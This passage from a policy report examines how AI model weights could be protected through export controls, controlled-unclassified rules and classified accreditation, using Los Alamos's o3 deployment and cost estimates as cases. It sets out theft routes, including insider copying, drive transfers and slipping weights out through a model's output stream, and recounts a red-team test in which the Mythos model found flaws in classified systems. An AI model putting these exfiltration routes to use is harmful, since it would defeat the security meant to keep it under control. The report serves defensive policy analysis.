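It is much less clear that an ordinary customer receives an export. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question gets an answer, not the weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), advised that using software remotely was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

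The government could reply that distillation lets a foreign company copy much of a model's ability by asking it enough questions. *Harvard Law Review* is sceptical, because the deemed export rule excludes object code even though skilled programmers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests that some answers might themselves be controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to develop equipment for cyberattacks. That would support controls on particular answers more easily than a ban on all foreign use.

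BIS tightened its position on remote access to computing power in November 2026, when it announced a rule on access to advanced chips and servers through data centres in other countries (BIS, 2026). The question of remote access to models probably remains open.

The legal argument is much simpler for weights. Rozenshtein calls them the cleanest fit for export law, and *Harvard Law Review* also says that giving someone access to them is probably a release of technology. A national laboratory could therefore receive the same kind of letter as Anthropic, and its foreign researchers might have to stop accessing the weights that same evening.

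None of this makes weights much harder to steal. A licence requirement restrains people who obey the law, but a foreign intelligence service would ignore it. The June controls may have slightly reduced the risk from insiders by removing some employees' access, but they governed who could use the models and didn't address how Anthropic guarded its servers. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, with separate filters that made Fable 5 safer. A thief who copied Fable 5's weights would have escaped those filters.

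### Category 4E091 and its compute threshold

The government had already written a more conventional control on weights, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule created an export category, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. BIS left out open-weight models because it judged that the benefits of letting developers publish the weights "currently outweigh the risks", according to *The Open Weight Paradox*.

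In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration told officials not to enforce the rule. The government did not formally rescind it until the November 2026 rule on remote computing, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), though people often describe the May 2025 instruction as the rescission.

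Category 4E091 had a big advantage over the June letter because it controlled the model weights and not the service, so a company could have kept answering customers' questions from its American servers. Developers also knew the threshold in advance, whereas Anthropic learned three days after releasing its models that they were controlled.

But the threshold had the usual weaknesses of a compute rule. BIS would have had to rely on developers' own compute figures or find a way to check them, and a developer with a more efficient training method could have trained a very capable model without reaching the threshold.

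Lowering the threshold would catch more of the dangerous models, along with many harmless ones. If the computation needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, BIS would have had to cut the threshold from 10<sup>26</sup> to about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> within two years to keep covering equally capable models. A large scientific model could easily exceed that lower threshold. Compute is still useful for deciding which models to test, but it is a poor basis for deciding which weights to restrict for years.

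### Was the directive a good idea?

The best argument for the letter is that it was fast. Classification rules don't usually cover a company's own weights, and Congress could not have passed a law in an evening. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the government's argument that if a model might give foreigners dangerous cyber abilities, the cautious course is to stop the export first and judge the technical merits later.

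This argument is more persuasive for weights than for access. No later order can bring back weights that a company has sent abroad, but a company that lets a foreign customer use a model on its own servers can cut that customer off the next day. Officials who suspected a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards had some reason to hurry, since people could use the model for attacks in the meantime, but a delay of a few days would not have given away the weights.

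Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but objects that officials acted without the clear and transparent process a statute could provide. Some observers suspected that officials held a grudge against the company. The Pentagon had already blacklisted it, the Defense Secretary publicly celebrated the export order, and officials reportedly had no plans to control other companies' models with similar abilities. Such suspicions are hard to disprove when the order is a private letter. Mayer Brown suggests a more regular alternative, in which BIS would put models with certain technical characteristics in a temporary public category that applied to every developer.

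R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues more broadly that export controls work only with a physical chokepoint, such as a shipment of numbered goods that inspectors can trace. That is right about software that anyone can download. A closed model is a partial exception because its weights sit on a limited number of servers, and the company can monitor what leaves them. But this chokepoint is only as effective as the company's security, which an export licence does little to improve.

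The directive also alarmed American allies. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concluded that Washington could cut allied users off from a leading model overnight, and that this would encourage other countries to build their own. A group of British companies that includes BAE Systems had just announced plans for a "fully sovereign" model. Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that most countries can't keep up with the leaders in training models but can run models on their own machines. It recommends negotiating guaranteed access, keeping open-weight models as a fallback and pooling resources with neighbours.

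If governments follow this advice, more of them will hold weights. Many of these will be copies of open-weight models, which there is no point in keeping secret. The copies that need protecting will be those a government has trained further on sensitive data and those an American company has licensed to an ally. Sending licensed weights abroad would be an export in the ordinary sense, so Washington would have a much stronger legal basis for stopping it than it had for cutting off Fable 5's users.

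### Controlled unclassified information

The other option short of classification is to treat weights as controlled unclassified information (CUI). President Obama created the CUI system in 2010 to replace a confusing collection of labels, such as "For Official Use Only", that agencies had invented.

Designating something as controlled unclassified information (CUI) is easier than classifying it, because the official doesn't need special authority or a finding that disclosure would damage national security. But the information must fit a category in a public registry, and each category is based on a law, regulation or government-wide policy that calls for protection. The government, or someone acting on its behalf, must also have created or possessed the information, so a company's own weights on its own servers don't qualify.

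The CUI registry had no category for model weights when the government set it up, so an official would have to find an existing one that fits. One category covers technical information with a military or space application, which would suit a model built for the armed forces. Another covers export-controlled information, so if BIS listed a type of weights, agencies could treat their own copies as CUI. A civilian laboratory's general-purpose model might fit no category, even if it was dangerous.

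Contractors that hold CUI usually have to follow Special Publication 800-171, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Pentagon's certification scheme uses the 2020 edition, which has 110 requirements. Contractors must, among other things:

- give access only to authorised users, and screen people first;
- use multifactor authentication for network access;
- keep logs that can trace actions to individual users;
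- encrypt the information when sending it or carrying it outside controlled areas;
- watch for attacks and practise responding to them.

For years, Pentagon contractors mostly assessed their own cybersecurity. Under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which the Pentagon began adding to contracts in November 2025, many contractors holding controlled unclassified information (CUI) will need an outside assessment every three years. A contractor that scores at least 88 out of 110 can pass conditionally, but it must fix the remaining problems within 180 days.

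In 2025 the Justice Department announced that Georgia Tech's research corporation would pay $875,000 to settle allegations that a laboratory doing cyber-defence research for the Pentagon had failed to run antivirus software and that the university had submitted a false security score. Georgia Tech had replied that no data was stolen and that officials had told it the research needed no cybersecurity restrictions. A university training a model could easily get into a similar dispute if its contract didn't make clear whether the weights were CUI.

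On RAND's scale, these requirements roughly match SL2, the level meant to stop professional hackers making a moderate effort. They are weaker in one respect, because a contractor may keep CUI on a properly protected laptop, while SL2 keeps weights on servers. They don't require SL3's copy-resistant interfaces or SL5's isolated network. NIST wrote them for information whose loss would have "serious" consequences, one step below "severe or catastrophic". For its most sensitive CUI, the Pentagon can add 24 further requirements, such as a round-the-clock security team and regular searches for hidden intruders. These would bring a laboratory closer to SL3.

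CUI is still a sensible choice for many models because it lets a laboratory protect an unfinished model from ordinary thieves without making its researchers wait for clearances. JASON objected to such labels, so the agency should apply the CUI label only to the weights file.

### One model under four sets of rules

Suppose a publicly funded university laboratory trains a model under a contract with a federal agency. Thirty people work on it, nine of them foreign nationals without green cards. The table shows what would happen to the weights under each set of rules, leaving aside the separate export exclusion for fundamental research.

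| Status | Who may handle the file | Where it may be kept | Punishment for a leak | Does publication end the control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Anywhere | None | There is nothing to end |
| CUI | Anyone with a lawful government purpose, unless the agency excludes foreigners | Systems that meet NIST SP 800-171 | Discipline, a lost contract or a civil claim; prison only if another law applies | Only if the agency releases the file |
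| Export-controlled | US citizens and green card holders; others if their country needs no licence or they have one | Anywhere in the United States; abroad with any required licence, or under strong end-to-end encryption in most countries | Up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for a wilful violation | Generally yes |
| Secret | People with a clearance, a signed agreement and a need to know | An accredited facility | Up to ten years in prison under the Espionage Act, or longer for helping a foreign government | No, only officials can declassify it |

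If the weights are CUI, all thirty people can probably keep working, on better-protected computers. If the weights are export-controlled, the nine foreign researchers may need licences, but the other twenty-one can continue much as before. One of them could take the file home on an unencrypted laptop without breaking export law, as long as no foreign person got access to it. If the weights are Secret, everyone without a clearance has to stop work, and the university has to find an accredited facility, which is far more expensive than meeting the CUI requirements.

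Export law allows a longer prison sentence than the Espionage Act's ten years for an ordinary leak, but its storage rules are looser than those for CUI. It also generally doesn't cover technology that someone has made available to the public without restrictions, so a laboratory that may not send its weights to one colleague in Paris might be free to post them publicly. This exception protects open publication, and its drafters probably weren't thinking of files that become more dangerous as more people have them. It is less clear whether the exception would also cover a copy that a thief had stolen and posted. Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if officials apply them at the right chokepoints, but once the weights are public, the file itself is no longer one of those chokepoints.

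The agency could combine the two lesser controls by treating export-controlled weights as CUI. The laboratory would then have to secure its computers and keep the file from unlicensed foreigners. That would probably be enough for a model that criminals might want but a major foreign government could build itself. For a more valuable model, the weak point would be the twenty-one Americans. The laboratory would have screened them, but nobody would have investigated their debts, foreign contacts or past conduct as thoroughly as for a clearance, and a foreign intelligence service would need to recruit only one.

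## OpenAI's weights on a classified computer at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designed the first atomic bombs, runs a commercial AI model on a classified computer network. The laboratory already had the guards, approved rooms, isolated networks and cleared staff that a university would have to acquire. But OpenAI owns the weights, and the laboratory can protect only its own copy.

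### Venado and o3

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 30 January 2025 that it would install OpenAI's latest reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on its new Venado supercomputer. It planned to move the machine to a classified network and share it with the other two US nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. OpenAI promised in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) to review nuclear uses selectively and to have researchers with security clearances advise on safety. It needs these researchers because it can't monitor an isolated network for misuse as it does its own service.

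Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that by 28 August Venado was on the classified network and running o3, a model that OpenAI had released publicly in April. Its planned uses included studying how plutonium ages and guarding against biological threats.

Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reported that an OpenAI representative brought the weights to the laboratory in May 2025, in locked metal briefcases and with armed security. Vox doesn't give a source for this, and the announcements from OpenAI and the laboratory don't describe the delivery. Vox also dates Venado's move to the classified network to August, while the laboratory says only that it happened earlier in the year. If both of Vox's dates are right, the weights were on Venado for about three months before the move.

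Vox reports that the move cut off a number of research projects. In its first year, Venado had supported work on materials, disease and the electricity grid. The laboratory had always intended the move, and it has planned two more AI supercomputers, one of them for less secret science. Vox expected both in summer 2026, but in early December the laboratory's news page still listed an article about testing chips for "upcoming systems".

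The same page has a headline about increased use of the OpenAI models on Venado after a year of partnership. The laboratory has added other AI tools to its classified network. In its magazine, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes Terrier, a chatbot that searches more than two million weapons documents. Its manager calculated that a person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue the whole archive.

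Terrier looks up relevant documents and answers from them, so its developers can check that a user has the clearance and need-to-know for a particular file. That check would be much harder if a model had been trained on the documents.

### How officials approve a computer for secrets

The general procedure for securing a classified computer is public, though the security plan for a particular machine normally is not. A contractor, Triad National Security, manages Los Alamos for the government, and a contractor must first get a facility clearance before it can hold secrets. Officials check whether foreigners own, control or influence the company, and its senior managers need personal clearances. A foreign government would struggle to reach the weights by buying into the company that guards them. It might find it easier to go through the suppliers of chips and software, which can have factories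 and programmers in many countries.

Staff can lock a document in a safe overnight, but a supercomputer fills a hall and runs continuously, so the hall itself must be secured with solid walls, approved locks and alarms. It usually stands inside a guarded area where people without clearances must have an escort. These measures stop burglars and make it difficult to plant a listening device. The laboratory can still admit people without clearances, as it did when it showed Vox's reporter around the computing centre in January 2026.

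The network must have no connection to the internet, which blocks the route most hackers would try first. It can still extend beyond one building, since scientists at Livermore, in California, also use Venado. Classified traffic between sites must go through NSA-approved encryption. An attacker might also tamper with equipment before the laboratory installs it.

Isolation would achieve little if anyone could walk out with a portable drive. The 400-gigabyte file from the earlier example would fit on a drive smaller than a phone and, at one gigabyte a second, would copy in less than seven minutes. Administrators therefore block or lock the ports on classified computers, keep an inventory of approved drives and record what people transfer. But they can't ban transfers, because someone has to bring in each new model and the software that runs it. In 2008 an infected flash drive plugged into a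 military laptop at a base in the Middle East spread foreign spyware to the Pentagon's classified networks.

A federal official must also authorise the computer system. The operator describes the system, estimates how much harm a breach would do and chooses security measures to match. Assessors test those measures, and the official then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The tests should catch weak passwords, insecure settings and well-known software flaws, but are likely to miss flaws that nobody has discovered yet.

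Everyone who logs in needs a clearance, which at the weapons laboratories is often a Q clearance, the Energy Department's rough equivalent of Top Secret. The background investigation makes it harder for a foreign service to place an agent or find an employee who badly needs money, but it can't guarantee loyalty. In the 1990s, for example, a cleared Los Alamos scientist copied nuclear weapons codes onto portable tapes. The laboratory should worry most about the few administrators who can read the weights file, since everyone else only needs to query the model.

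Inspections continue after the machine starts work. Independent inspectors from the Energy Department test the guards and try to break into the networks, sometimes without warning. This helps keep standards from slipping, though a careful insider could still copy files between visits. Staff also have to carry each software update onto an isolated network and install it, so a known flaw may stay unpatched longer there than on a well-run commercial server.

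A laboratory that meets the rules for classified computers has some of the protection that RAND reserved for SL5, its level for stopping the most capable states. Its network is isolated, and its staff have had background checks that few companies could match. But those rules mainly protect information that authorised people are supposed to read, and hardly anyone needs to read a weights file. RAND's SL4 therefore adds a hardware limit on how fast information can leave the machines that hold the weights.

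Limiting the machine's output rate can greatly slow theft of the weights. If one user's session outputs 50 tokens, or about 200 bytes, a second, an attacker who hid pieces of the 400-gigabyte file in that stream would need about 63 years to extract all of it. With a thousand simultaneous sessions, the attacker would need about 23 days, so the limit has to apply to the machine's total output. Accreditation alone doesn't require such a limit. An accredited laboratory might be close to SL5 against hackers on the internet but well below it against one of its own administrators.

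### What Mythos found in classified systems

In June 2026 a US official, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that Anthropic's Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government computer systems during a test. Finley (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* that the company had worked with US intelligence agencies under Project Glasswing, its programme for using the model to secure important software. The model found some of the flaws within hours, but the official said this didn't mean the model could have exploited them in that time.

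Senator Mark Warner had described the results much more dramatically at a hearing on 11 June, saying that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

The official's version is safer to rely on because Warner was repeating what someone else had told him, and people outside computer security often use "broke into" loosely. A program can contain a serious flaw that attackers can't reach, and on an isolated network they have to get in first. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, also makes clear that this was a red-team exercise, in which testers play the part of attackers, not a breach by outsiders. The published accounts don't specify whether the testers gave the model a starting point inside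 the networks.

Even if the cautious version is right, accreditation does not prove that a system is secure. Officials had presumably authorised these systems, and a model still found flaws in them within hours. Other models may be able to do the same. More than 100 cybersecurity experts who wanted the government to lift its June export controls on Anthropic wrote that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good at these tasks". Their aim may have influenced that judgement, but if they were right, foreign intelligence services could search for similar flaws with models they already have.

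Defenders have an advantage because they can run a model on the network itself, and a foreign service usually can't. A laboratory with a capable model on its classified network could use it to look for weaknesses there, and search again after every update. That is a good reason to put strong models on classified networks, provided staff can fix the flaws as fast as the model finds them.

### The laboratory's copy and the company's copies

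When staff put a file on a classified computer, they have to treat that copy as classified until someone approves its release, because the drive may have picked up secrets from the system. This applies even if the contents were already public and no official has decided that the weights themselves are secret, and it doesn't affect copies elsewhere.

In August 2025, o3 was answering questions about plutonium at Los Alamos and about homework on OpenAI's commercial service. A foreign intelligence agency that wanted the weights therefore had little reason to attack a nuclear weapons laboratory.

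The classified network protected scientists' questions and the model's answers. These may be worth as much to a spy as the model, since a weapons designer's questions reveal which problems the designer hasn't solved. The network also let scientists use the model with secret data, which they could not legally have typed into the public version.

CSIS, a Washington think tank, warns in *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* that attackers will turn to partners with weaker security as the laboratories become harder to penetrate. It cites the example of Silk Typhoon, a China-linked group that has used stolen access keys and compromised cloud accounts to collect sensitive data. CSIS also says that isolated weapons networks are "not immune to cyberattacks" and that the unclassified research systems around them are more exposed.

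CSIS suggests that the partnerships might discourage some theft. If a company's AI work shares computers with nuclear research, the US government could mistake an attempt to steal AI secrets for spying on its nuclear weapons and respond more harshly. Some thieves might stay away for that reason, but others might misjudge the risk, and a commercial theft could then lead to a confrontation between nuclear powers.

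The government also uses OpenAI's models outside classified networks. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reported that agencies could use the company's GPT-5.6 models through a version of ChatGPT Enterprise approved under FedRAMP, the federal programme for authorising cloud services. For ordinary office work, this is cheaper and simpler than maintaining a separate copy. The government therefore relies on OpenAI's security for some uses and its own for others, even when the underlying model is the same.

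### When the government would have the only copy

An accredited facility can protect a whole model only if no equally useful copy exists elsewhere. The table below shows how this depends on where the weights came from.

| Weights on the classified network | Where else a thief could look | What the facility protects |
|---|---|---|
| A company's model, unchanged | The company's servers | The users' questions and the answers |
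| A company's model that the laboratory has trained further | The company's servers, for the original model | What the extra training added |
| A model that a company built only for the government | The company's development servers, unless it has deleted its copy | Possibly the whole model, depending on the contract |
| A model that the laboratory trained on its own classified computers | Nowhere, if no copy has left | The whole model |

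The last case would take far more computing power than Los Alamos needs to run o3. Venado has 2,560 AI chips. If each performed 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, the machine would need almost 18 months at full speed to train the 400-billion-weight model from the earlier example. By the time it finished, companies would probably have released better models.

Further training is much easier. Venado could train the same model on another 10 billion tokens in less than three hours at full speed. A laboratory with this much computing power is therefore more likely to end up with its own version of a company's model than with one it built from scratch. The announcements describe Los Alamos as running o3 and don't mention training it further. If the laboratory trained it on secret data, the new version could be worth protecting long after the original had lost its value.

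An unchanged copy of the weights loses value quickly. Open-weight models have overtaken o3 since 2025, so a thief who wanted its general abilities could now download something better. Even if OpenAI deleted every other copy, the one at Los Alamos would probably fail the classification order's damage test.

A government could also get the only copy by paying a company to train a model in an accredited facility from the start. Before the first checkpoint exists, officials and the company would have to agree on who may keep copies, where the backups go and whether the company may build commercial products on the model. If they wait until the model is finished, ordinary servers and backup systems may already hold dozens of copies.

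### The plan for more high-security computing

Los Alamos already had a supercomputer and a classified network when the OpenAI models arrived, but few other agencies have both. NSPM-11, the June memorandum on national security AI, therefore ordered a roadmap for computing access. The White House science adviser and budget director had until 3 September to write it with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies. The roadmap had to include new AI computing facilities with "appropriate high security requirements" and a range for testing AI in national security work.

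The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) described the memorandum as "driving the buildout" of such facilities. The memorandum orders only a plan, and makes the facilities and test range depend on available funds. It doesn't require officials to publish the roadmap, so the passing of the September deadline is not evidence that construction has begun.

Officials had until 3 October to write basic AI security practices for national security agencies and standard ways of testing high-security AI systems. Under the memorandum, the security practices are expected to be published after a review. These practices could do more to protect weights than the buildings do. Existing accreditation rules cover walls, alarms and clearances, but a laboratory holding weights also needs to know how much data may leave the machine, how many administrators may read the file and who must check a new model before it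 goes onto the network.

The memorandum also directs agencies to acquire the most advanced models quickly, so that national security staff don't have to use worse AI than the public. Most of those models will come from companies that keep selling them to other customers, so new government facilities would mostly hold duplicates, like the one at Los Alamos. To protect such a model from theft, officials would also have to help secure the company's data centres. The memorandum allows this through partnerships with willing companies, which can include joint attack exercises and the kind of technical support that defence contractors get. A company that declined the help could still sell its models to the government, and its servers would then be the easiest place to steal them from.

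## What accreditation would cost a national AI laboratory

Los Alamos already had most of what it needed to run o3 on a classified network, but most AI laboratories would have to start from nothing. By a rough estimate, accreditation for a team of 100 people over five years would cost an extra $2 million to $64 million at Los Alamos and $60 million to $241 million at the Swiss AI Initiative, the academic programme behind Apertus. About two-thirds of the Swiss cost would be for computer chips that nobody outside the project could use.

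### Two very different budgets

The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Laboratory Tables* list $5.13 billion for Los Alamos in fiscal 2026. According to CSIS, Congress separately gave the department $150 million to spend through 2026 on building AI models with its laboratories and industry. The department's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists a further $115 million for using AI to speed up nuclear security work.

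The Swiss programme has far less cash. The ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland* announced 20 million francs for 2025 to 2028. That is 5 million francs a year, or $6.25 million at an assumed rate of $1.25 to the franc.

The Swiss AI Initiative's main resource is time on Alps, a shared public supercomputer with more than 10,000 AI chips. In 2025 the initiative aimed to hand out 10 to 20 million chip-hours but had only about 2 million francs for project staff, so most of its researchers must be paid from elsewhere, chiefly by the universities. If we also assume that a chip-hour is worth $2, 10 million of them bring the programme's yearly resources to about $26 million.

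### Rooms and guards

The US Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) calculates the cost of a 700-square-metre facility in the United States. Ordinary office space costs $252 per square foot. Soundproofing and other special construction add $202, and security labour, which includes people who watch the builders, adds $227. The total is $681 per square foot, or about $7,300 per square metre. With radio shielding and the highest threat rating, the same formula gives about $10,600 per square metre.

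Those are 2012 prices, but they are close to recent ones. Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) suggests around $500 per square foot ($5,400 per square metre) for large facilities and often more than $1,000 ($10,800) for small or complex ones. The low estimate therefore uses the Corps's $7,300 without adjusting for inflation, and the high one raises the $10,600 by half. Adding 9% for design and 5% for contingencies, the factors in the Department of Defense's *DoD Facilities Pricing Guide* (2026), gives $8,400 and $18,200 per square metre.

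Guarding a big site costs less per employee. Los Alamos has $156 million for site security in fiscal 2026 and $41 million for information technology and cybersecurity. Together, these come to about $12,000 for each of the 16,487 employees counted in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *2025 Economic Impact on New Mexico*, and 3.8% of the laboratory's budget. The same two items take up 7% of Livermore's budget, based on figures in the Department of Energy's *Laboratory Table* (2026).

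A small laboratory can't buy security at that rate per head. One guard post takes about five people to staff day and night, whether it protects 50 researchers or 5,000. By an older count, Los Alamos National Laboratory had 330 guards in a workforce of about 14,150, or one for every 43 people. A Swiss team with 50 people in secure rooms and a single post would need about five guards, or one for every ten people.

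### Background checks and waiting times

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does most US background investigations. In the year from October 2026, a civilian agency pays $5,890 for a Top Secret investigation, or $6,361 for priority service (DCSA, 2025). Checks abroad add $990, and continuous monitoring costs $83.40 a year. A Secret investigation costs $455.

The wait matters more than the fee. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) projects an average of 146 days for top-tier personnel vetting in April to June 2026, from the first paperwork to the decision. That is down from 220 days in the summer of 2025 but still nearly twice the government's target of 75 days. These averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases.

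The improvement may not last. The council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) show pending investigations rising from 98,000 in January to more than 152,000. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, has also found the official data on clearance times too unreliable for proper oversight.

About 80% of workers can start their jobs on a preliminary decision, which takes around 24 days at the top tier. That helps a laboratory hire people, but it doesn't by itself let them see classified files. Los Alamos can avoid most of the wait by choosing people who already have clearances.

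### The estimate

Suppose that ten of the 100 people at Los Alamos and 50 of the 100 in Switzerland are foreign nationals who can't get a clearance. In the low case for Los Alamos, cleared colleagues take the ten places. In the high case, 40 members of the team need new investigations. In the low case for Switzerland, the 50 keep working on unclassified parts of the project. In the high case, the initiative replaces them with people it can clear.

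Switzerland's information security law has its own rules for rooms and checks, so using American prices for the Swiss team is itself an assumption. The low Swiss figure breaks down as follows:

- **Chips:** 1,000 at $40,000 each, including installation and networking, come to $40 million.
- **Electricity:** one kilowatt per chip at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour costs $6.6 million over five years.
- **Rooms:** ten square metres for each of 50 people and 200 for the machine, at $8,400 per square metre, cost $5.9 million.
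- **Security staff:** five guards and three security officers at $150,000 a year each cost $6 million over five years.
- **System authorisation:** six specialists working for a year at the same rate cost $0.9 million.
- **Investigations:** 50 at $5,890, plus monitoring, cost $0.3 million.

A thousand chips running all year would supply 8.8 million chip-hours. That is close to the 8.5 million the programme allocated in its third call for large projects, according to EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*. The high Swiss case includes 4,096 chips, the most that the developers used to train Apertus, according to The Decoder's *Swiss AI Initiative introduces Apertus as a fully open language model*. It also includes 1,500 square metres of rooms at the higher price, 25 security staff, 20 person-years of authorisation work and 100 priority investigations with checks abroad.

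In the low case, Los Alamos uses its existing rooms and part of the Venado supercomputer, and adds two security officers and two person-years of authorisation work. In the high case, it buys 1,000 chips, builds 500 square metres of new rooms, spends ten person-years on authorisation and pays the site's average security cost for all 100 people.

| Five-year cost in $ million | Los Alamos, low | Los Alamos, high | Swiss, low | Swiss, high |
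|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated chips | 0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 163.8 |
| Electricity | 0 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 26.9 |
| Secure rooms | 0 | 9.1 | 5.9 | 27.3 |
| Guards and security officers | 1.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| System authorisation | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Investigations and monitoring | Under 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| **Total** | **1.8** | **63.5** | **59.7** | **240.6** |
| Average per year | 0.4 | 12.7 | 11.9 | 48.1 |
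| Share of yearly cash budget | 0.01% | 0.25% | 191% | 770% |

Los Alamos could absorb even the high figure, though that figure is more than 40% of the $150 million that Congress set aside for AI models at all the department's laboratories. The Swiss programme would need nearly twice its yearly cash budget even in the cheapest case. If its computing time on Alps is counted as income, the cost falls to between 45% and 183% of its yearly resources, but the programme can't use computing time to pay guards. In its 2026 call, EPFL capped exceptional funding for a project's staff and research costs at 200,000 francs, about a third of what one round-the-clock guard post would cost each year.

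Only the investigation fees, the basic building prices and the Los Alamos security budget come from official documents. The number of chips and their price are assumptions, and they affect the totals most. Raising the price by $10,000 a chip would add $10 million to the low Swiss total and $41 million to the high one, while doubling every investigation fee would add less than $1 million to either.

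US government and industry spending follows a roughly similar pattern. The latest published total appears to be for fiscal 2017, in the Information Security Oversight Office's *2017 Report to the President*. Government agencies spent an estimated $18.39 billion on classification that year, and industry another $1.49 billion. Protecting and maintaining classified computer systems took 36% of the government's share and personnel security only 12%. Management, oversight and planning took 30%, which suggests the Swiss estimate allows too little for administration. The office couldn't audit the figures agencies sent it, so they are only a rough check.

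The Swiss team could train the model on Alps and move only the finished weights into an accredited room, where eighty chips would be plenty for running the model and doing some further training. With everything else unchanged, this would cut the five-year cost from $59.7 million to about $17 million. But the weights would have spent months on a shared machine, where someone might already have copied them.

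### Months, people and idle machines

If 50 researchers each earn $150,000 a year and wait 146 days for a clearance, the laboratory pays them $3 million before they are cleared, ten times the price of their background investigations. The researchers could still write code or study smaller models while they wait, so perhaps half of the money would be wasted.

Some of the 50 who couldn't get a clearance would probably leave, since they would be shut out of the most interesting work. If 20 left and replacing each cost half a year's salary, that would add another $1.5 million. Half a year's salary is almost certainly too low for the few people whose knowledge the project depends on. *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (Tschirhart and Stockton, 2025) mentions estimates that nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China, and many of them would struggle to get an American clearance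 even after changing citizenship.

A dedicated machine also wastes computing power. When one team on Alps stops to analyse its results, another can use the chips, but on a classified machine they stand idle unless another cleared project can take over. A machine that is busy half the time costs about twice as much per useful hour as one that is always busy. The initiative would free some time on Alps by leaving, so Swiss science as a whole would lose less than the initiative would.

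### The commercial route and rented space

Companies seldom reveal what they spend on guarding weights, so there is no good public price for reaching RAND's SL4 or SL5. But a company aiming for SL5 would have to buy most of what an accredited national laboratory buys, including an isolated network and secure rooms. In the low Swiss case, investigations and system authorisation together cost $1.2 million, about 2% of the total. Isolation is the main expense, and a laboratory pays for it whether a government or a private assessor approves the result. At SL3, the weights could probably stay on Alps with better access controls, which would save the $47 million for chips and electricity.

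Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, told Tschirhart and Stockton that SL5 wouldn't require a whole organisation to work in a secure facility. Putting ten people in the Swiss secure rooms instead of 50 would lower the estimated cost only from $59.7 million to about $56 million. It would still help greatly, because 40 fewer people would wait for clearances and the foreign researchers could keep most of their work. Nevo also expected a national AI project to need more protection than most SCIFs offer, including checks on where its hardware came from, so an accredited laboratory that wanted SL5 would have to spend more than estimated.

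Renting avoids much of the initial expense. Bryan Construction's *The Importance of Aerospace & Defense, and the Role SCIFs Play* describes Nooks, a company that offers shared accredited rooms by subscription. These rooms suit a small team that needs desks but are unsuitable for housing a thousand chips. For computing, a laboratory could use another government laboratory's classified machine, as Livermore uses Venado, or one of the cloud regions that Amazon and Microsoft run for secret US government work.

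If an accredited centre charged $4 per chip-hour, twice the assumed ordinary rate, training a model like the larger Apertus would cost $17.5 million. This assumes the run would take about 4.4 million chip-hours, with the chips working at 40% of their top speed. Two such runs in five years would cost $35 million, while buying 1,000 chips and housing and powering them for the same period costs about $48 million. Renting is therefore cheaper for a laboratory that would use its own chips less than about a quarter of the time.

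Renting space for a finished model is cheaper still. At the same rate, a server with eight chips would cost $280,000 a year. But the laboratory would have to trust the centre's administrators, and a Swiss laboratory renting from an American provider would put its secret weights within reach of the US government. A national centre shared by several Swiss agencies would avoid that problem, provided each agency could hide its weights from the others.

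### When the spending makes sense

Accreditation is worth paying for if it prevents more harm, on average, than it costs. Suppose a model on a well-run commercial system has a 5% chance of theft each year and accreditation cuts this to 2%. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. The low Swiss option costs about $12.5 million a year, including lost time and staff departures. To justify that spending, a theft would have to do at least $420 million in damage, which is roughly the annual cost divided by the three-percentage-point reduction in risk. If accreditation cut the risk by only one percentage point, the threshold would be $1.25 billion.

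At Los Alamos, the threshold is about $12 million because the low option costs so little there. For a finished model on a rented server, with ten cleared people and one security officer, the threshold is about $15 million, assuming nobody stole the weights during training.

Apertus would fall far below the Swiss threshold even if its developers had never released it. At $2 per chip-hour, another government could train its own version for about $9 million in computing time, so theft would save it very little. Even the $78 million that RAND cited for training GPT-4 is well below $420 million. A laboratory like the Swiss one could justify building its own accredited facility only for a model that cost far more to reproduce, or one that could do great harm if misused, for example by helping someone shut down a country's hospitals.

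## Japan's 2024 clearance law and other new civilian regimes

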